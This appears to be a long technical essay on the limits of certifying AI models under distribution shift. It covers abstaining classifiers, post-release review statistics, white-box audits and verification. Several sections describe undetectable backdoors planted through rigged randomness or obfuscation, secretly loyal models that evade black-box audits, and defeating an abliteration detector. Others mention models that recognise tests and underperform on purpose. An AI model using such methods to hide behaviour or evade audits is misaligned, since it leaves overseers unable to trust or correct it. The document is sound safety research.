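1. Train a classifier h that gets every labelled example right.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on all the labelled examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only inputs the system would still answer.
3. If there is such a rival, abstain wherever it disagrees with h, and search again.
4. Stop when no such rival is left.

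Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The correct function agrees with h on every labelled example, so it is a possible rival, and the search would not have stopped if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the sample. Since Rejectron never abstains on a training example, it will rarely abstain on new inputs from P.

Suppose a classifier has to learn the range of temperatures at which a vaccine keeps. The training data contain "safe" readings at 3 and 7 degrees and "unsafe" readings at 2 and 8. The lower end of the range must be between 2 and 3 and the upper end between 7 and 8. If the classifier abstains in those two gaps and answers everywhere else, it can't make an error under any distribution.

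This gets harder if every training reading is "unsafe", say one at each whole degree from −20 to 40. The safe range could then lie in any gap between neighbouring readings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 deployment readings are between 4 and 5 degrees, and no other gap contains more than 10. A classifier that abstains between 4 and 5 and answers "unsafe" everywhere else makes at most 10 errors, or 1%. Choosing that gap requires the deployment readings, because the training readings don't show where to abstain.

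A version of the theorem holds even if an attacker with white-box access chooses the deployment inputs after seeing h. This is possible because the learner chooses S after those inputs arrive, whereas a tester who issues a certificate before release must commit before seeing them. PQ learning therefore suits tasks that can wait for a batch of inputs. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images once a day.

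### How much the system may refuse

The theorem limits abstention only on P. If every refrigerator in a warehouse runs at 7.5 degrees, the vaccine classifier abstains on all of that warehouse's readings, and the guarantee still holds.

The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For the customer who uses the assistant only for letters to patients, that distance was 0.9, so this bound would allow abstention on more than 90% of requests. A ratio bound is better here. No request is more than ten times as likely from this customer as in testing, so the abstention rate is at most ten times the rate on P. If P and Q have no inputs in common, neither bound rules out abstaining on everything.

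Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. They then tested SelectiveNet, an earlier system that learns when to abstain without seeing any deployment inputs, on a set in which half the letters were capitals. It got 0.81% of its answers wrong but abstained on 45.9% of the set, mostly on the capitals. In another set, half the images were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet got all of these near-copies wrong. A simplified version of Rejectron, which compared training inputs with deployment inputs, had low error on both sets and seldom abstained on ordinary letters.

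Abstention also increases when the task is noisy. If the best function in the class errs on 2% of inputs in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that abstention on P and errors on Q are both below 5%. Abstention may also be more common for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for a task such as classifying gender from photographs, where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces could abstain far more often on dark-skinned ones.

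The chat assistant's policy counts needless refusals as failures, so abstaining on every harmless request in an unfamiliar dialect gives a risk of 1. PQ learning therefore doesn't restore a certificate of low worst-case risk for the assistant. It could at most help a developer who would much rather the assistant refuse a student than give someone a recipe.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

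In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner decides only once for the whole deployment whether to output a classifier with a certified error or reject the deployment as shifted. Klivans and colleagues designed it because Rejectron has to find the best function in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as the average of x₁ or of x₁x₂. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between training and deployment, the method rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

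This works for functions that lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. The average of any low-degree polynomial depends only on the distribution's moments. If the training and deployment moments match, the gap is also small in deployment, so low training error carries over.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. The table gives the main cases from both papers, where d is the number of input features and ε is the error allowed beyond any unavoidable error. "Random bits" means each feature is an independent fair coin flip.

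| What the procedure learns | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule through the origin | Gaussian and similar (isotropic log-concave) | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any linear rule, error-free labels | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any linear rule, some wrong labels | Gaussian or random bits | d to a power of about 1/ε² |
| Several linear rules that must all hold | Gaussian or random bits | d to a power of about (number of rules)⁶/ε² |
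| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |
| Shallow logical formula of size s | Random bits | d to a power of about √s, times logarithmic factors |
| Network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, without extreme concentrations | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Deeper networks whose units respond smoothly | Bounded or light-tailed | Exponential in a quantity that grows with width, depth and 1/ε |

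The procedures assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but some running times are enormous. For a linear rule with 20 features, some wrong labels and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^130 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For certain other classes, Klivans and colleagues prove that the time must grow exponentially with the number of features. Conditions such as "Gaussian" or "random bits" also don't describe the text people send to a chat assistant.

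A fast method needs some assumption of this kind. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if a method must work for every training distribution, testable learning is as hard as PQ learning. A procedure that rejects a whole deployment has detected some difference from the training data. They repeat the procedure on smaller and smaller regions of inputs to find the regions that are mostly new, and abstain only there. PQ learning seems to be computationally infeasible even for linear rules, so testable learning seems to be too. A learner that can get the correct label for any input it chooses avoids this difficulty for linear rules.

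Early procedures could also reject a deployment over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept when the total variation distance is at most of order ε. It also gives the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several of the classes in the table. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) adds other classes, including larger logical formulas on random bits.

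When no function in the class is always right, the certified error includes a term λ, the lowest combined error on training and deployment data that any single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid some dependence on λ. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ can't generally be estimated without labels from deployment. The procedure may therefore accept and certify an error of "λ plus 1%" without anyone knowing what λ is.

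Even without a shift, the standard bound is loose. If the best function errs on 5% of inputs, λ is 10%, and the bound adds another 5%, for a total of 15%. Stavropoulos's method reduces the total to 10%.

### Why a finished model gets no certificate

All these results certify a classifier that the procedure builds from a known class of functions. A tester who receives a finished chat assistant has no such class to search.

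The tester could try to adapt Rejectron by having it learn whether the assistant fails on a given input. This would work if the assistant were known to fail on at most one input. If the test found no failures, the system would abstain on any untested input that made up more than 1% of the deployment sample, so it would err on at most 1% of that sample. For example, it would abstain on the one Gaelic sentence that everyone on the forum copies, because that sentence would exceed the 1% threshold.

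But if the failures can form any pattern, the model could fail on any untested input. To keep the guarantee, the system would have to refuse nearly all untested inputs, which include almost every long prompt. The adapted method therefore needs the same kind of outside knowledge about the model as a certificate issued before release.

### Agents and text generators

An agent takes many actions in a row, and one early mistake can put it in a situation that its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. Its agent imitates an expert and compares each action with those of a few other policies that also fit the expert's training data. It stops at the first disagreement.

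A self-driving car trained on dry roads would in theory pull over in a blizzard. The developer would need recordings of an expert driving in the new conditions, but the recordings wouldn't have to include the steering commands. The guarantee covers only what happens before the car stops, so it excludes any danger from standing still on a snowy road.

For text, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that combines several models. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and is less likely to accept it if some of the models would rarely have given it. After a set number of rejections, the algorithm abstains. With three models, the chance of acceptance is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models assign to the response, divided by the average of all three. If one model always gives a recipe and the other two never do, the algorithm never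 accepts the recipe.

If two of the three models always give the same recipe and the third always refuses, each attempt has a 50% chance of returning the recipe, and ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of returning it at least once. The method therefore depends on enough of the models being safe on the same request, which is doubtful for closely related models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the protection is also much weaker when an adversary controls the unsafe models.

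Another approach is to check every answer and withhold those that fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which must prove to a fixed checking program that each answer is right. The checker must reject wrong answers from any possible model, so a shift in the inputs doesn't make it accept them. However, the rate at which the model's answers pass the check is an average over one distribution and could fall to zero on another.

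This requires a task whose answers a program can check, such as factoring a number. For open-ended questions, the checker may have to be another language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, such a checker's verdicts were close to chance.

### Reviewing samples after release

A developer can also wait until people are using the model, draw a random sample of their conversations and have a judge score them. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the zero-failure bound applies without any assumption about how deployment differs from testing. Being able to recognise tests also doesn't help a model pass this review, because the model has already answered when the review begins.

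Suppose the chat assistant handles a million conversations a week, and its developer wants to certify each week that it failed in less than 0.1% of them. The developer can certify one week at 95% confidence by reviewing 2,995 conversations and finding no failures. Over a year, the developer issues up to 52 certificates. If the true failure rate stayed at 0.1% all year, there would be a 93% chance of at least one false certificate.

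To be 95% confident that none of the year's certificates is false, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the 52 weeks. Each week then requires ln(52/0.05) / −ln(1 − p) reviews, where p is the limit.

| Weekly limit on the failure rate | Reviews to certify one week | Reviews each week to certify all 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 692 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,944 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,467 |

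At two minutes per review, 6,944 reviews take six people working full time. As in testing before release, allowing a few failures makes a good model more likely to pass but requires more reviews. With about 13,100 reviews and up to three failures allowed, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.01% would pass in 96% of weeks instead of about half, but the reviews would take eleven people.

Developers who may prefer an alarm to a weekly certificate can use a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, described in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), that makes no assumption about the nature of the shift. It calculates an upper limit on the model's risk before release and a lower limit on its average risk since then. The lower limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. If it rises above the upper limit, the alarm sounds, because the model has probably become worse. The absence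 of an alarm doesn't certify that the model is safe, since the lower limit can be low simply because there are few reviews.

The average failure rate since release can also be slow to reflect a change. If the assistant fails 0.01% of the time for 50 weeks and 1% of the time after that, the average takes another five weeks to reach 0.1%, even if the developer measures it perfectly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the delay before detection as something to minimise while limiting false alarms. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), some monitors need few labels or none, but they rely on a second model that predicts errors or on an assumption of covariate shift. Their guarantees are therefore no longer free of assumptions.

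### Failures that reviews miss or find too late

The first weekly certificate arrives after a million conversations, and a failure rate just under the limit would mean almost 1,000 failures among them. The developer can release the assistant to a few users first, but those users may behave differently from later ones. A hospital has a better option if its staff can read every letter before it goes out, because they can stop a bad one.

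Random reviews are also unlikely to find rare, serious failures. If the assistant gives out one recipe a week, 6,944 reviews have a 0.7% chance of including that conversation. After a year and 52 recipes, the chance that no reviewer has seen one is still 70%. The developer can focus on conversations that a filter flags as suspicious, but the filter might miss a request in Gaelic. Even when a reviewer finds the conversation, the user already has the recipe.

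The developer may not be allowed to review every conversation. Williams and colleagues based their forecasts only on conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats. If reviewers can't see a fifth of an assistant's traffic, a 0.1% limit on the failure rate in the rest gives an overall limit of only 20.08%, because every unseen conversation could be a failure. Attackers can choose to use the part that reviewers can't see. A developer who has published the model's weights may have no conversations to sample, because users can run their own copies.

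Each certificate also covers only the week from which the sample came. Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak on the forum just after a clean review, and 1,000 of the next week's million conversations use it successfully. The next review, of 6,944 conversations, will almost certainly include at least one of those, but by then the assistant will have given out the recipe 1,000 times.

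## Whether access to the model's internals removes the limit

All the guarantees so far depend only on a model's outputs. A tester who has seen a billion answers from one of the small circuits of Theorem 3.10 may still be unable to tell whether it ever fails, but a tester who has the wiring diagram can look for the comparison that makes it fail.

The proof of the T/N bound fails when the tester has white-box access, because it relies on a flawless model and a model with one flaw looking the same to the tester. A network's design and weights determine the probability of every response to every request, so two models that respond differently must differ in design or weights. A tester who can inspect the design and weights therefore has all the necessary information about the model, but still has to calculate whether any request leads to a bad response, which may take far too long.

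Black-box access and the demand to cover every shift therefore cause different problems:

| | A stated, limited set of shifts | Every shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Random testing gives a limit, such as 5.1% for a total variation distance of 0.05 | Impossible without testing nearly every input or knowing something about the model's class |
| White-box access | The same limit, with fewer samples for some rare failures | Possible in principle, but the calculation may be infeasible |

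### Do auditors need the weights?

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals helps auditors, partly because white-box attacks are stronger. Gradients show how each small change to an input would change the output, so an auditor can use them to calculate which pixels of an image to alter. Without gradients, the auditor has to estimate them from many queries or reuse an attack developed on another model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models, whose weights the attackers could use.

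An auditor with white-box access can also alter the model's activations directly. The auditor may never guess the sentence that triggers a backdoor, but may find it easier to reach the internal state that sentence produces. The auditor can then fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples, which may restore abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

These methods are still searches, so they give only a lower bound on worst-case risk. Casper and colleagues also make the more ambitious argument that understanding a model's mechanism can give evidence that a failure doesn't exist. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Black-box tests can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could use the model's internal representations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence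 that the model treats them alike.

The logic is sound, because a model can't act on information it no longer has. But failing to find such a classifier doesn't prove that none exists, and the auditor can only examine the representations of the prompts tried. The argument also doesn't help with the chat assistant's Gaelic gap. The assistant has to represent the language of a request to answer in it, so the information that triggers the failure will always be present. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thoroughly analyzing large models' mechanisms is an open challenge.

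Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the design of the untrained model. None of these determines how the finished model behaves, since the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. Queries provide evidence about the model that people will use. The same queries also work after a developer changes the model's design, and they reveal fewer trade secrets than the other kinds of access.

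Cen and Alur add that people in a hiring department can misreport how they would judge an application, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only for the inputs in the audit, so a model that recognises tests can still behave differently in use.

Their argument is stronger as a warning against relying on internals alone. An auditor who finds a suspicious pattern of activations still has to show that it leads to a recipe, and the most direct way is to make the model produce one. Cen and Alur don't claim that black-box access is always sufficient, and give the example of a Facebook ranking formula that weighted emotional reactions five times as heavily as a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation.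 An earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or abandon it.

White-box access also creates security risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.

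### Srivastava's probe theorem

Srivastava proposes a theorem in which white-box access seems to remove the obstacle of rare triggers. The tester has a probe, which examines the model's internals as it processes an input and flags the input if it appears to be a trigger. Let α₀ be the share of ordinary inputs that the probe correctly leaves unflagged and α₁ the share of triggers that it flags. The probe's quality is

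γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags inputs at random. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the model's deployment risk to within ε_R, with probability at least 1 − η, from

m ≥ 18 / (γ² × ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. The share of triggers in testing doesn't appear in the formula.

A probe that flags 90% of triggers and 5% of ordinary inputs has γ = 0.85. The tester would need about 1.37 million inputs of each kind to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

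But this tester has both access to the model's internals and samples from deployment, and the black-box testers in Srivastava's other theorems had neither. The samples are enough by themselves, because the judge can score the model's outputs on them, as in a review after release. By Hoeffding's inequality, this method reaches the same accuracy without a probe, using ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²), or about 18,400, inputs. That is one seventy-fourth as many as the tester with the probe needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that access to internals solves the problem.

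A probe could still be useful if nobody is allowed to read the deployment outputs, because a program can count flags without showing anyone the conversations. If the probe in the example flags 9.25% of deployment inputs, the tester can calculate that 5% are triggers: (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.05. To calculate the risk, the tester also needs the average loss on triggers, which Srivastava takes from the test inputs. But when only one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, the probe flags about 555 ordinary inputs for every trigger it catches. The theorem's sample size doesn't account for this, because the proof treats an average over the flagged inputs as if it were an average over the whole test sample.

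Srivastava's correction for the probe's errors is also mistaken. If a probe never flags an ordinary input but flags only half of the triggers, everything it flags is a trigger, so the average loss on flagged inputs is already right. The formula still divides that average by γ = 0.5, which doubles it. If the model always fails on triggers, the corrected loss is 2, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

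A repaired theorem would still require the tester to know how often the probe detects the triggers that occur in deployment, and the tester can measure this only on known triggers. Suppose the probe flags 5% of ordinary inputs and also 5% of a new kind of trigger. It will then flag 5% of deployment inputs whatever share of them are these new triggers, and the tester will estimate that share as zero even if it is 100%.

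Srivastava also considers a tester who uses a substitute for the deployment distribution. A version of the total variation bound then applies, so the tester again has to know how far deployment may differ from the sample.

### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A verifier uses the weights to calculate a range that must contain the model's output for every input in some region. If the whole range satisfies a rule, no distribution shift within the region can make the model break that rule.

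For example, suppose a very small network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so bounding each term separately gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one term is zero in each half and the limit falls to 1, which proves the rule for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

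Splitting can take a lot of computation. If a network has 40 such terms and each may be zero or positive, there are up to 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A verifier can often rule out many of them together, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Large models have far more than 40 units. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, notes that frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, which makes even comprehensive audits expensive, and a proof is more demanding than an audit.

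Transformer encoders read a text and can return a verdict on it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether any input leads to a given verdict. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, no algorithm can always answer this question. For encoders that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, an algorithm exists. But in some of the cases they examined, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

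The rule also has to be a mathematical statement about the output, such as "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 2%." "The response is a recipe for a listed chemical" doesn't qualify, because it depends on what the words mean and what a reader could do with them. The assistant could give the recipe in code, or spread the steps over several harmless-looking answers. A ban on particular words is easy to state formally, but it would miss a recipe in Gaelic and block a safety leaflet that uses those words.

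A developer could define a harmful response as one that a second network flags. The verifier could then try to prove that the assistant never produces a flagged response. Even if the proof succeeded, any harmful response that the second network missed would count as safe, so the verifier would still need to show that the second network is right about every response the assistant could give.

Random sampling also makes the rule harder to state. Chat models normally give every possible next token some probability, however small. Unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens, almost any text has some chance of appearing, so the rule "never print this recipe" cannot strictly hold. The developer would have to set a maximum probability for printing the recipe and prove that no prompt raises the probability above it.

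Proofs are more practical for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can send an email only through a short program that first checks for a person's approval. If a developer proves that program correct, no email will leave through it without approval, whatever the model outputs. The proof covers every shift and every possible model, but only for actions the program controls, so it doesn't stop the assistant from writing a recipe in its reply.

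### Why Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question

Some researchers make the broader claim that no algorithm can verify advanced AI at all. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will stop. For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A to the end and then opens a safe. The new program is dangerous only if A eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always recognise a dangerous program could also predict whether any program will stop.

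Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to AI systems that can run any program and modify themselves. The chat assistant is more limited. Its prompts have a maximum length, it performs a limited number of calculations for each token, and its developer can cap the length of its answers. Every run therefore ends, and the number of possible inputs is finite. A tester with unlimited time could calculate the probability of a bad response to every input. Gumbau Mezquita states in a corollary that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any fixed, finite system.

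Two of his other results don't apply to certifying a fixed model on known hardware. One is that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations, of which there are infinitely many. The other is that no general method can predict whether a system will remain safe after it rewrites itself, which matters for a system that keeps retraining itself.

For a fixed model, the remaining obstacle is computing time. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, which has about 10^44 positions, a finite number but too many for any computer to work through. He also proves that checking a fixed system can be intractable for some safety rules. This worst-case result doesn't show that any particular model is hard to verify. For example, a program that refuses every request is easy to verify, despite Rice's theorem.

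An agent that can write files and run indefinitely is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers. A developer can make it finite again by limiting its storage and number of steps, though there may still be far too many possible runs to check.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

A dishonest trainer can make the calculation hard on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient black-box tester can detect, and others that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data.

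One construction uses random Fourier features, a training method that draws random numbers to define features and then learns how much weight to give each. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows the method, except that they draw the random numbers from a rigged distribution. Under the standard assumption that certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without the backdoor's secret key can efficiently tell the rigged numbers from correctly drawn ones. A second construction does the same for a simple type of network with one hidden layer.

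Goldwasser and colleagues point out what this means for certificates of robustness. Imagine a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an efficient tester with full access who certifies them with probability a. If a trainer can plant this kind of backdoor in that method, then

P(tester certifies the backdoored classifier) ≥ a − a negligible amount

If the gap were larger, the tester's verdicts would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Yet the backdoored classifier misclassifies a slightly altered version of every input. The inequality has the same form as the T/N bound, but here the tester is limited by computing time instead of queries.

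The proof covers very few real systems. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained model's weights don't follow a known distribution, so there is no reference for what honestly generated weights should look like.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and always give the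 same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Their method works in four steps:

1. The trainer converts the network into a Boolean circuit.
2. The trainer adds a check that applies a public function to part of the input and compares the result with a stored number. If they match, the backdoor opens.
3. The trainer obfuscates the circuit.
4. The trainer converts the result back into a network.

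The public function turns a short secret into a number twice as long, so a random number of that length is very unlikely to have a matching secret. With secrets of 128 binary digits, the chance is at most 1 in 2^128. If the stored number is random, the check almost certainly never passes, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation then makes the two circuits indistinguishable. If the trainer instead generates the stored number from a secret, the backdoor works, but nobody can efficiently tell that number from a random one. The circuit with the working backdoor is therefore also indistinguishable from the honest one. A digital signature in the trigger prevents people who have seen one altered input from making their own.

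For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt, assuming a suitable way of hiding messages in text is available. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. A buyer can also simply refuse an obfuscated model. The theorem shows that having the weights isn't always enough, but it gives little reason to expect such a backdoor in a model whose developer releases ordinary weights.

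Evidence about how a model was trained can help when inspecting its weights is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the tester supply the random numbers used in training, or that several parties generate them together, and that the trainer prove it followed the agreed procedure. This takes considerably more computation than training alone. It also works only if the trainer provides nothing but computing power, because a client who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

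### What audits of internals can detect

Most planted flaws are easier to find than the cryptographic ones. *AI Integrity* concludes that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, and recommends combining these methods with audits of the training data.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a case in which black-box methods failed. The models in the study secretly favour a particular person or organisation, but only under certain conditions. An auditor with a list of suspects and conditions could test every combination. At 20 simulated conversations per combination, the paper's example figure, testing 1,000 suspects under 1,000 conditions would take 20 million conversations. The auditor would also need to run ordinary models for comparison, since extreme prompts can make those look loyal too.

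The paper suggests that white-box methods might do better, but it doesn't test any on these models. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that simple linear probes can detect "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor that changes their behaviour. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and gives a warning if the total passes a threshold.

An audit of the weights can work well until someone tries to defeat it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests a method for detecting whether someone has edited a model to remove its refusals. The auditor compares the model's weights with those of a trusted original and looks for the mark such an edit leaves. Six ordinary fine-tunes didn't hide the mark, even as the models became less restricted. But a model trained specifically to evade the detector succeeded. Giving the auditor an already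 edited model as the "trusted original" also defeated the audit in both cases tried, and it needed no training.

Probes are also vulnerable to distribution shift, because a probe is a classifier built from examples. If it catches all of 299 known deceptive answers, the zero-failure bound limits its miss rate to about 1% for answers drawn from the same source. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of deception that the source doesn't contain. Some signals carry over to new kinds of input, as Heidari and colleagues found for test awareness, but not nearly reliably enough for a certificate.

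Even an imperfect probe could make reviews after release much more effective. A weekly review of 6,944 random conversations had a 0.7% chance of including the one recipe among a million conversations. A probe that catches 95% of recipes and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would flag about 10,000. Reviewing 6,944 of those at random would give a 66% chance of finding the recipe, as long as the probe still catches 95% of recipes when the requests are unlike those used to build it.

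## What safety reports, safety cases and laws infer from tests

Developers publish test results to support conclusions about what a model can do and how it will behave. Kaur notes that regulators have begun to treat these results as their main empirical evidence. The same results can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all, so a reader has to check the wording of the conclusion as well as the score.

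### Four claims and what each one assumes

The table shows four kinds of claim that the chat assistant's developer could make, after finishing its tests, about recipes for listed chemicals.

| Claim | Example | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The assistant can write a working recipe | The judge is right that the recipe works |
| It does X at a given rate under stated conditions | It gives a recipe in less than 0.1% of requests like those tested | The tests are independent draws from those conditions |
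| It cannot do X | It doesn't know how to make the chemical | The testers would have drawn out the ability if it existed |
| It will not do X in deployment | No user will get a recipe | Deployment stays close to testing, or any flaw is common enough for tests to find |

One confirmed recipe is enough to show that the assistant can write one. By Kaur's formula, if a testing procedure would mistakenly report a recipe 1% of the time, a reproduced recipe multiplies the odds that the model can write one by 100.

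Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the model, how testers drew out its answers, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and how they sampled. For example, if the developer tells the judge to count partial recipes too, the rate may rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. Nobody else can check a rate that is reported without these details.

Clean results are much weaker evidence that the assistant can't write a recipe, because a model that rarely writes one would usually pass too.

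Kaur lists three requirements for a test to support a claim about deployment. The test must be large enough to separate real differences from noise, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and a pass must reflect something more general than success on those particular items. Running more tests of the same kind helps only with the first requirement.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators have overlooked the difficulty of generalising from tests to untested cases because tests work so well for cars. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because a slower crash involves less force. This law of physics lets one test cover a range of crashes that nobody has staged. There is no known equivalent for prompts. An assistant that refuses a cleverly disguised harmful request in English may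 still answer a plainly worded one in Gaelic.

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests from children. Its benchmark has six requests, and the word "help" happens to appear in all the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it answers a dangerous question if a child asks it without using that word.

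Their conclusion that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future is too strong. If the manufacturer draws 299 requests at random from real conversations with children and the toy passes them all, the failure rate in such conversations is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. This calculation needs no theory of how the toy works. The six-item benchmark fails because someone wrote its requests by hand and they shared an accidental clue. The conclusion does hold for requests unlike those in the sample, because chatbot testers have nothing comparable to the physics that engineers use to extend crash-test results to new conditions.

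### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability argument, which says that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it or its user tried. It usually goes through these steps:

1. Describe the harm and the ways in which the model could contribute to it.
2. For each way, choose test tasks that are no harder than the real thing.
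3. Show that the model fails these tasks even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it.
4. Conclude that the model can't make a serious contribution to the harm.

An inability argument would be a very good certificate if it could be proved, because it would cover nearly every distribution shift at once. If the assistant does not know how to make a chemical, no change in its users or their wording could extract the recipe, unless the users supplied the missing knowledge themselves. The developer would therefore not have to predict what users will send.

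The difficulty is in step 3, which testers call elicitation. A refusal doesn't show a lack of ability, because an assistant that can produce the recipe may still refuse. Testers therefore switch off filters, supply tools, allow many attempts and sometimes fine-tune the model. If they still can't get the recipe, that is evidence of inability only to the extent that these methods would have worked on a model that had the ability.

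Kaur's formula for failed red-teaming campaigns applies here too. Suppose the testers start with a 50% probability that the model has an ability, and never report an ability that isn't there. If they would draw out a real ability 90% of the time, a failed attempt lowers that probability to 9%. If they would do so only 30% of the time, it falls only to 41%. A report that lists 500 failed tasks without any information about elicitation therefore omits the most important number, which is how often the testers would draw out a real ability.

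Even a well-supported inability argument may stop holding after release, because users can find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or, if the developer has published the weights, train it further. It therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a list of changes that would require reassessing it. The argument may also have been wrong from the start if the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

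### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and revised it three days later. The changelog includes small wording changes that narrow the report's claims. One revision clarifies that certain passages concern risks from failures like those already found in this model, "not all future alignment risks". Another clarifies that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

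Both revisions make the claims narrower and easier to defend. Without the second revision, a reader could have taken a test of one part as evidence about every part and the connections between them.

The report also relies on evidence besides tests of the finished model. Anthropic lists how people use its models, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of the training data and environments as separate kinds of evidence. Such evidence suits a claim about deployment, which needs assumptions that black-box results can't supply. How much each kind adds depends on its quality, and experience with earlier models is weak support if the new one is more capable.

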